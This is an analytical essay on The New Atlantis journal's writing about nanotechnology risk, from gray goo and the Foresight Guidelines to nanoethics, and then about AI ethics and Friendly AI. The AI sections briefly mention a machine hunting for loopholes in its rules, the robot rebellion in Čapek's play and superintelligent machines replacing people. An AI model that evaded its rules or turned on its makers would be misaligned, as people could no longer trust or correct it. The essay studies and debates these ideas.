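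Besides alerting people, the heat would limit how fast the machines could work. By the same arithmetic, finishing in three hours would release more than 250 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun and would raise the surface above 700°C. Living matter would burn long before the surface got that hot, leaving the machines nothing to consume. Machines that wasted a thousandth as much energy could work that fast without burning the living matter, but Freitas knew of no design for one.

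Keiper wrote that the slow version would cause an "almost undetectably small" rise in temperature. The rise is 4°C, more than six times the global warming measured over the twentieth century. Freitas had said only that it was close to the threshold for *immediate* detection. Keiper also left out the slowest case, in which the machines work too slowly for thermal monitoring to detect them. Freitas thought this would take many years, that regrowing plants might replace part of what the machines consumed, and that people could still find the machines by sampling soil, sea and air.

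Once people detected such machines, they would still have to stop them. Freitas relied on defensive robots as sophisticated as the attackers, built in advance and kept ready. He worked out, for example, how a fleet of tiny machines could drag a net through the whole atmosphere in about a day. Nobody can build such a fleet. Keiper says that 20 months leaves "plenty of time" to organise a defence, but this assumes that the defenders already have molecular manufacturing. If only the attackers had it, 20 months might not be enough.

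### From accident to intent

By 1990 Drexler no longer thought an accident was likely. He compared assemblers to cars, which need petrol, oil and brake fluid, and said that no accident could let a car run on tree sap in the wild. In the same way, a machine designed to work in a vat of special fluid would stop outside it. Freitas agreed that machines able to eat the biosphere would be hard to design and very unlikely to arise by accident.

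The comparison is persuasive for a single escaped machine but weaker over many generations, because cars do not copy themselves. If a self-copying machine's instructions changed slightly with each copy, it could in principle evolve as bacteria do, and designers would have to prevent this.

Keiper accepted the comparison and saw that it depends on the designer's good intentions. He wrote that no sensible engineer would build a machine that could live in the wild, but "a terrorist might. Or an enemy nation." Safety features protect people from a well-meaning engineer's mistakes, but someone planning an attack will leave them out.

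Keiper then turned to narrower attacks, drawing partly on Freitas. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk came from fairly simple machines that live on one uniform material, such as the rubber and tar of tyres and roads, textiles, wiring insulation or paper money. Freitas did not say that someone would have to release such machines on purpose, and he added that regular monitoring and decontamination might deal with them. Keiper presented the examples as targets for a "more focused attack" and left out the remark about monitoring.

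The idea of machines that kill only one species, one group of people or one person is Keiper's own. He introduced it with the words "though Freitas doesn't say as much", which is only partly right. Later in his paper, Freitas considered malicious attacks, including one on a human body, and estimated how many monitoring devices inside the body it would take to catch it early. But he did not discuss machines that target people by ancestry or identity. Keiper gave no calculation for such machines, or for the mind-control systems and invisible listening devices he mentioned next. He was more careful about claims that nanotechnology would lead to new kinds of nuclear warhead, and complained that the analysts making them had apparently confused nanotechnology with microtechnology.

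### Relinquishment and the Foresight Guidelines

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had made gray goo famous in April 2000 with his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics mainly require knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves. A small group, or even one person, could then do damage that had once required a state. Joy proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous lines of research under international treaties, with inspections to verify compliance.

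Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Keiper called the essay a "screed" and presented it mainly as a warning about gray goo. This undersells it, since Joy also worried about malicious individuals, the danger Keiper himself took most seriously.

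Keiper thought relinquishment could not be enforced because small laboratories could hide the work. Drexler had made much the same case in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He argued that biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no obvious place to draw a line. He added that inspectors can look for reactors and missiles, but not for microscopic machines in a laboratory they do not know about. He also feared that a ban that worked only in democracies would give the lead to a more repressive state.

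This is a strong objection to a ban on the whole field, but it is hard to reconcile with Keiper's call for an Apollo-style programme to build an assembler. If the first assembler needs an effort on that scale, a small laboratory could not build it in secret, and inspectors would have something large to look for. The objection becomes much stronger once someone has built the first assembler and others know how to copy it, though Joy could reply that this is a reason to stop before then.

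Freitas, who did not want to stop nanotechnology, recommended a narrower ban. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial machines that forage and copy themselves, but would have allowed computer simulations of them. Keiper's essay does not mention this proposal. Four years after making it, Freitas argued with Merkle in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that trying to block the whole field would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would mostly delay the responsible groups working on defences.

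Drexler's supporters preferred self-regulation. They drafted the Foresight Guidelines at a workshop in California in February 1999, and according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) the first public version appeared in June 2000. Their model was the rules that biologists had accepted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. The Foresight Institute text forbids machines that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and suggests several ways to build this limit in:

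- The machine depends on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- It cannot copy itself without a signal broadcast from outside.
- Its instructions are encrypted so that any copying error scrambles them, which would prevent the machines from evolving.

Joy took part in a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance.

No company had adopted the Guidelines by 2003. As Keiper pointed out, most firms were doing mainstream work, so they had no self-copying machines to control. His objection to Joy also applies to the Guidelines in the case of deliberate attacks, though he did not consider this. A laboratory that could hide from treaty inspectors could hide just as easily from the random inspections that the Foresight Institute hoped might one day enforce its rules. The institute argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent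 effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Guidelines that 99.99 per cent of laboratories followed would have the same weakness, because the rest could still build a weapon.

The Guidelines still have one advantage over a ban, because they let responsible researchers keep working, and those researchers may develop defences before they are needed. How much this helps depends on whether the defences would work. Joy thought that a protective shield of tiny machines would itself be extremely dangerous, since it might malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect. The Guidelines are much more useful against accidents, because an honest engineer has good reason to follow them. But Drexler, Freitas and Keiper all thought accidents were less likely than deliberate misuse.

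### Drexler and Phoenix in 2004

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing does not need small self-copying machines, since a factory with its parts fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for The Times Higher Education Supplement, called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He said he had sketched a worst case in 1986 because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits that they ignored the risks. He did not regret raising the risks, but he wished he had begun describing desktop factories sooner and had picked a less catchy name. He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

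The New Atlantis reported on the paper that summer in *Notes & Briefs*, a short item signed by its editors, which Foresight Institute's *New beginnings in nanotechnology policy* credits to Keiper. The item said that Drexler had "thoroughly backed away" from gray goo, while noting that he had called it extremely unlikely for a decade. It also made clear that Drexler and Phoenix wanted to turn attention to weapons, economic disruption and political abuse, and were not declaring the technology safe. By contrast, Drexler complained that the Sydney Morning Herald had him saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and then, two sentences later, warning of powerful weapons.

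Drexler's argument holds for manufacturers, because they want cheap products and a machine that forages in the wild would be harder to design and no better at making them. But he also said that "anyone" would lack an incentive to build such a machine, which is not true of someone who wants to destroy crops or roads. He accepted in the same article that no physical law forbids runaway copying.

Fixed factories do not remove the danger of rapid growth either, because factories that can build other factories can keep doubling in number. They would need people to supply them with materials and power, but a government that owned one could soon have thousands and use them to make ordinary weapons that never copy themselves. Drexler considered this kind of danger more serious than gray goo. He wrote that the chief risk lay in what people would choose to do with the technology "in a world dominated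 by economic and strategic competition".

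## Judging technologies that do not yet exist: nanoethics in 2007 and the journal's writing on AI

By 2007 many scholars were studying the social and ethical effects of all kinds of nanotechnology. They had federal grants, many conferences and a new journal, *NanoEthics*. That spring, in "Nanoethics as a Discipline?" for *The New Atlantis*, Keiper argued that they had started too soon.

### Keiper's case against nanoethics

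Keiper compared the new field of nanoethics with bioethics, which began in earnest in the 1960s. Doctors had been treating patients for thousands of years by then, so bioethicists could apply old methods of ethics to problems that already existed. But nanoethicists were often studying the effects of machines that might turn out to be impossible.

The contrast is slightly overstated. Leon Kass, later the first chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, was already criticising in vitro fertilisation in 1971, seven years before the first human birth by this method. But scientists had by then produced rabbits this way, so Kass knew fairly precisely what he was judging, while nobody knew that about molecular manufacturing.

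Keiper had grown more cautious. In 2003 he wanted a national programme to build an assembler, but in 2007 he wrote of devices that "do not now, and might not ever, exist". The National Research Council's review, which he cites, may have contributed to this change.

Keiper found three problems in nanoethics. The first was factual, in that writers went from current laboratory work to the wildest predictions as if these were bound to come true. Some officials did the same. The National Cancer Institute gave nanotechnology a key role in its plan to "eliminate suffering and death from cancer" by 2015, a goal that was not met, since cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year.

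The second problem was political, since many of the proposals had no realistic chance of adoption. Keiper asked how arms control could come about before the weapons exist. Governments came close to this in 1995, when they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army was known to have used them in war, though prototypes existed. Molecular weapons had no prototype, and negotiators would have struggled even to define what they were banning.

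Third, following Rubin, Keiper complained that nanoethicists took values as given, either by surveying the public or by borrowing popular goals such as "sustainable development", and seldom asked which human goods were worth defending.

### The chain of uncertainties

In his most useful argument, Keiper lists the steps between an idea and its consequences. An imagined technology may be impossible. If it is possible, it may never be developed. If it is developed, it may not turn out as expected, and even if it does, it will have unintended effects.

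Keiper gave no figures, but an invented example shows how quickly the doubts multiply. Suppose that an imagined technology has a 50 per cent chance of being possible, a 50 per cent chance of being built if it is possible, and a 50 per cent chance of turning out roughly as expected if someone builds it. The chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5 per cent. Someone who finds each step plausible can easily miss that the whole forecast is probably wrong.

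A 12.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe is still a good reason to prepare. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and preparation would reduce the damage by a tenth, it is worth spending up to $12.5 billion on preparation. Scholars also study many possibilities at once. If eight unrelated scenarios each have a 12.5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one comes true is about 66 per cent.

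The chain is a better argument against *detailed* preparation, because a plan for one version of a technology may be useless if another version arrives. For example, people worried for years about assemblers escaping from vats after Drexler had replaced the vats with fixed factories in his proposals. Keiper objected to scholars who wanted to direct the consequences of nanotechnology as well as anticipate them. He accepted that we cannot avoid forecasting, and quoted the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel on why.

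### Three replies and Keiper's answer

The New Atlantis published three letters about the essay, with a response from Keiper. In the first, the historians Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts denied that nanoethics was early. They wrote that the industries behind nanotechnology and their problems were old. Microelectronics, whose transistors were becoming small enough to count as nanotechnology, was over fifty years old. It had left 29 Superfund sites, places on the federal list for cleaning up toxic waste, in one California county. Yet no group of professional ethicists had studied its effects.

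Keiper answered that pollution and offshoring had been major policy concerns for years without the help of ethicists, and that a broad enough definition of nanotechnology can include any industry's problems. He was right about the definition, which is close to the "grab bag" Khushf had rejected. But the example of pollution supports the historians' case, because officials took up the problem in the early 1980s, after solvents had leaked into drinking water.

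Rosalyn Berne of the University of Virginia talks with nanotechnology researchers about their values. She wrote that early reflection would at worst have little or no effect, and at best would reach scientists while they could still change what they were making.

Patrick Lin, director of the Nanoethics Group, a small research organisation, argued that it is better to be early than late, just as governments plan for several kinds of terrorist attack without knowing which will come next. He noted that ethical debate is slow, so people who wait for a technology to arrive will probably react in haste, as he thought they had to Dolly the cloned sheep. He wanted ethicists to work alongside scientists and revise their judgments as the facts changed. Lin's is the best of the three replies because it accepts Keiper's chain. Ethicists can consider several possible futures without knowing which will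 happen, and drop some as the evidence comes in.

Keiper replied to Berne that premature ethics could do harm by producing reckless policies that encourage bad uses of nanotechnology or hold back good ones. He asked Lin whether the world would be better if universities had employed automobile ethicists in 1900, with their own journal, *CarEthics*. He also rejected the idea that ethics must "keep up" with technology, arguing that ethics applies lasting principles to a technology as it actually develops.

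Keiper's joke about cars works less well than he thought, because early critics of the car were right about something important and too few people with power listened. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson and others warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, and the United States took about seventy years to remove it from fuel for ordinary cars.

Keiper gave no example of a reckless policy that nanoethicists had caused. The only local regulation he mentioned, in Berkeley, California, required companies to disclose their work with nanomaterials. So far, Berne's worst case, that nanoethics would have little effect, looks closer to what happened. But *NanoEthics* now covers new and emerging technologies in general, which supports Keiper's view that nanotechnology was too thin a subject for a discipline of its own.

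His point about lasting principles is stronger. Doctors can apply the same idea of consent to each new device, but they need to know what the device does. Learning that takes time, which is a reason to start early.

### Rubin and the extinctionist project

Machines more intelligent than people were part of the nanotechnology debate from the start. In his 2003 essay, Keiper quoted an unnamed congressman who told the House that nanotechnology might create intelligences that protect us, compete with us or "simply regard us as pets". Keiper was struck that the congressman said this without outrage. In 2007, Keiper cited the clause on superhuman AI in the 2003 nanotechnology act as a sign of how certain some legislators were that great ethical questions were coming.

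Congress was right to raise the subject, though assemblers have had no part in AI's progress. AI systems run on computer chips with nanoscale parts. If those chips count as nanotechnology, as Mody and his colleagues thought they should, the clause was a good forecast.

Rubin had already set out the journal's main objection to such machines in its first issue, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, where he described the "extinctionist project". His main targets were Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers to overtake the human brain and people to copy their minds into machines. Moravec believed that a person is a pattern that could survive the loss of the body.

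Rubin wrote that the extinctionists and their critics were both "speculating" about what was feasible. He asked whether the future the extinctionists promised would be good for anybody, not whether they were right about the technology. That future attracts people because it offers an end to suffering, death and unsatisfied desire. But a copied mind would think much faster, forget nothing and have different senses. Rubin thought it would have so little in common with the original person that the self might have died. He compared the copy and the original to an adult and the baby he once was, whom the adult cannot remember.

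The comparison weakens his case, because most people believe that the baby and the adult are the same person and that growing up is good for the baby. Rubin's second argument is better. He argues that compassion and curiosity are human traits, so we cannot count on machines with a different nature to have them or to treat us well. This argument applies to any machine much more capable than its makers and does not depend on copying minds.

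Rubin saw little promise in trying to limit the power of computers, because they were so useful and there was no natural place to stop. He wanted people to defend love, courage and charity as parts of a finite human life. His later *The Rhetoric of Extinction* treated AI, robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together, as parts of one promised remaking of human life.

In 2007, Keiper wanted basic agreement on the facts before any serious ethical discussion, while Rubin put the facts aside and judged the goal. People can decide whether they would want machines to replace them without knowing whether it is possible, but they cannot write a safety rule without knowing what is possible.

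### "Friendly" AI in 2011

In 2011 Rubin published another essay in the journal, "Machine Morality and Human Responsibility", which drew on Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". In a summary for The New Atlantis, Ari Schulman explained that even if the robots had worked as planned, people would have had less and less left to do, and that the robots' rebellion only exposes this problem.

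Keiper and Schulman responded in The New Atlantis with *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*. They conceded that thinking about machine morality "could be a big waste of time", but gave two reasons for doing it anyway. First, advocates of superintelligent machines were gaining influence and needed an answer. Second, military robots could already act with some autonomy, and advanced autonomous weapons seemed close.

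The second reason fits what Keiper had written about nanoethics, because the robots existed. The first reason doesn't fit, because Drexler also had influential followers in 2007, and Keiper did not think this made nanoethics timely.

They mainly criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading theorist of "Friendly AI", who wanted to build machines that would want to be good. He thought rules alone were not enough, because a machine that did not share the rules' purpose would look for loopholes. He defined a friendly machine as one that does what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death, bodily change or violation of someone's personal environment.

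Keiper and Schulman tested this definition on a robot babysitter. When a child asks for ice cream, the robot has to weigh the fat and sugar against the child's sadness, and decide what to do if the child starts eating without permission. If the child wants to climb a tree, the robot must consider that taking risks may be a necessary part of growing up. They also imagined an armed robot watching a man about to shoot someone. Whether the robot shoots him or does nothing, a person will probably die. They concluded that to guarantee ethical behaviour, programmers would first have to "solve all of ethics".

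This is a good argument that no one can guarantee a machine will behave well, but it does little to show that a machine couldn't behave well most of the time. Parents already hire human babysitters, who haven't solved ethics either. Keiper and Schulman were also confident that a machine without longings of its own could not understand ours. They took this from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who traced purpose to the needs of living bodies. Even if a machine never feels hunger, it could learn to predict what hungry people want, which is much of what a babysitter needs.

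### The journal's AI essays since 2018

Some of the journal's writers doubted that intelligent machines were possible. In 2006 The New Atlantis ran Mark Halpern's essay on the Turing test with the subtitle "On the fallacy of thinking computers". Rubin (2018) was more open to the idea, noting that systems using deep learning were closer than earlier ones to teaching themselves, and that making a human-like mind might not be "a fool's errand" in the long run.

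The New Atlantis has had no single position on AI risk. Schulman made his own view plain in 2023 in the subtitle of his symposium essay, which the journal's *Mind & Human Nature* page gives as "This time, believe the hype." In the same symposium, Adam Elkus argued that people who predict an AI apocalypse overrate the power of raw intelligence.

Burbidge (2025) argued in *AI Ethics Is Simpler Than You Think* that builders should shape AI more than regulators do. He thought ethics had to start by recognizing that AI is "a simple and limited instrument", and he rejected talk of an all-purpose tool taking over everything. He thought programmers would learn the right standards by doing their work well, as doctors and accountants do.

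Brian Boyd answered Burbidge in *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, published in The New Atlantis. He agreed that AI needs virtuous programmers but said that they also need companies that let them act on their principles. His example was OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and which he said had pushed out many of the programmers who believed in its original aims. This is a serious problem for Burbidge's proposal, because a programmer's good character does little if the company can replace that programmer.

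Boyd also wrote the founding document of a new AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The document appeared in the summer 2026 issue of The New Atlantis. In *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd wants people to ask who they are and hope to become before they ask what to do about AI. He opposes Silicon Valley's transhumanism and takes ordinary people's unease seriously, following what Kass called "the wisdom of repugnance". His examples include a sermon written by a chatbot and an AI companion that demands more money to continue a conversation. Unease is a reasonable place to start, though Boyd grants that such feelings may provoke more than they prove. People also felt uneasy about in vitro fertilisation, which most now accept.

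Other writers in the journal saw different dangers. According to The New Atlantis' *A More Political Science* page, Robert Bellafiore's summer 2025 essay presents the race with China as a dilemma in which America can either win by adopting dehumanising technologies or protect itself from them and risk subjection to a totalitarian power. Drexler had raised a similar worry in 1986 about banning nanotechnology only in democracies. Coffey (2026), in *The Future Belongs to Those Who Resist It*, criticised Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI for concentrating on war, unemployment and oligarchy. She thought the more insidious threat was that AI would degrade human experience itself.

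### How the earlier doubts have aged

By late 2026 AI systems could hold long conversations, write and run software, and do important work in science. Boyd accepts that AI in some ways "surpasses us". Burbidge had called it a "simple and limited instrument" less than a year earlier, which is hard to defend as a description of what AI can do. These abilities are also strong evidence against the expectation that machines would fail at intellectual work. They do not settle whether AI systems really think, because a philosopher can hold that a machine does not think however well it performs.

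Rubin's 2003 essay has held up better because he declined to predict that the technology would fail. Moravec and Kurzweil were broadly right that computers would rival people at many kinds of intellectual work. But nobody has copied a human mind into a machine, so the part of their forecast that Rubin most objected to remains speculation.

Keiper and Schulman made one good forecast in 2011, that armies would find waiting for a human decision too slow. Boyd cites reports that operators of Maven, an American system that selects targets, have too little time to check its information before approving a strike. A person still gives the approval, as military doctrine required in 2011, but may do little more than press a button.

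Their objection to Friendly AI has a more mixed record. Chatbots answer everyday questions about children and ice cream sensibly without anyone having solved ethics. They learned much of this from enormous amounts of human writing, which few people writing about machine morality in 2011 expected. Their developers still cannot guarantee good behaviour, however. Keiper's chain of uncertainties applies well here, because the technology arrived in an unfamiliar form. Lin's reply also applies well, because people who had waited for chatbots before thinking about machine morality would have started in late 2022, when the products were already in wide use.

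None of this makes molecular manufacturing more likely to work. AI advanced because engineers could build systems, test them and improve them, which nobody has yet been able to do with an assembler.

### Common authors and outside critics

Some of the links between the journal's nanotechnology and AI essays are documented. Keiper took the term "extinctionist project" from Rubin in 2003 and cited him again in 2007. In 2011, Keiper and Schulman, who is now the journal's editor, replied to Rubin's AI essay. Rubin was a contributing editor in 2018, and The New Atlantis published a review by him in 2024. Burbidge and Boyd share the journal's interest in human goods, but this is only a resemblance. Burbidge relies on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, while Boyd's council is modeled on the Council on Bioethics.

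The journal has been more consistent in its hostility to utopian belief than in its views on what is feasible. Keiper compared Drexler's followers to a church, and Rubin described the extinctionists' promise as a kind of technological salvation. But Keiper thought Drexler's machines could work, while Halpern called the idea of thinking computers a fallacy.

James Hughes, a sociologist and former director of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote that the journal "has published influential attacks" on AI, nanotechnology, biotechnology, reproductive technology and life extension. This is a fair description of Rubin's essays on AI, in which he attacks the extinctionists' goals, though he did not want to limit computers. It does not fit Keiper's work on nanotechnology well. In 2003 Keiper proposed that the government try to build the first assembler, which was more than most of the field's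 supporters in Washington proposed. In 2007 he attacked nanoethicists, partly because he feared they would hold back useful products.

Other critics have focused on the journal's bioethics. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin treated it as typical of a conservative movement she called "mean-spirited, mystical, and emotional". Jonathan Moreno, a liberal bioethicist, found in it "a very dark vision" of science, but thought its writers were right to ask about the ends of research as well as the means. Moreno's description fits the nanotechnology essays better than Hughes's does, although Keiper was enthusiastic about the assembler.
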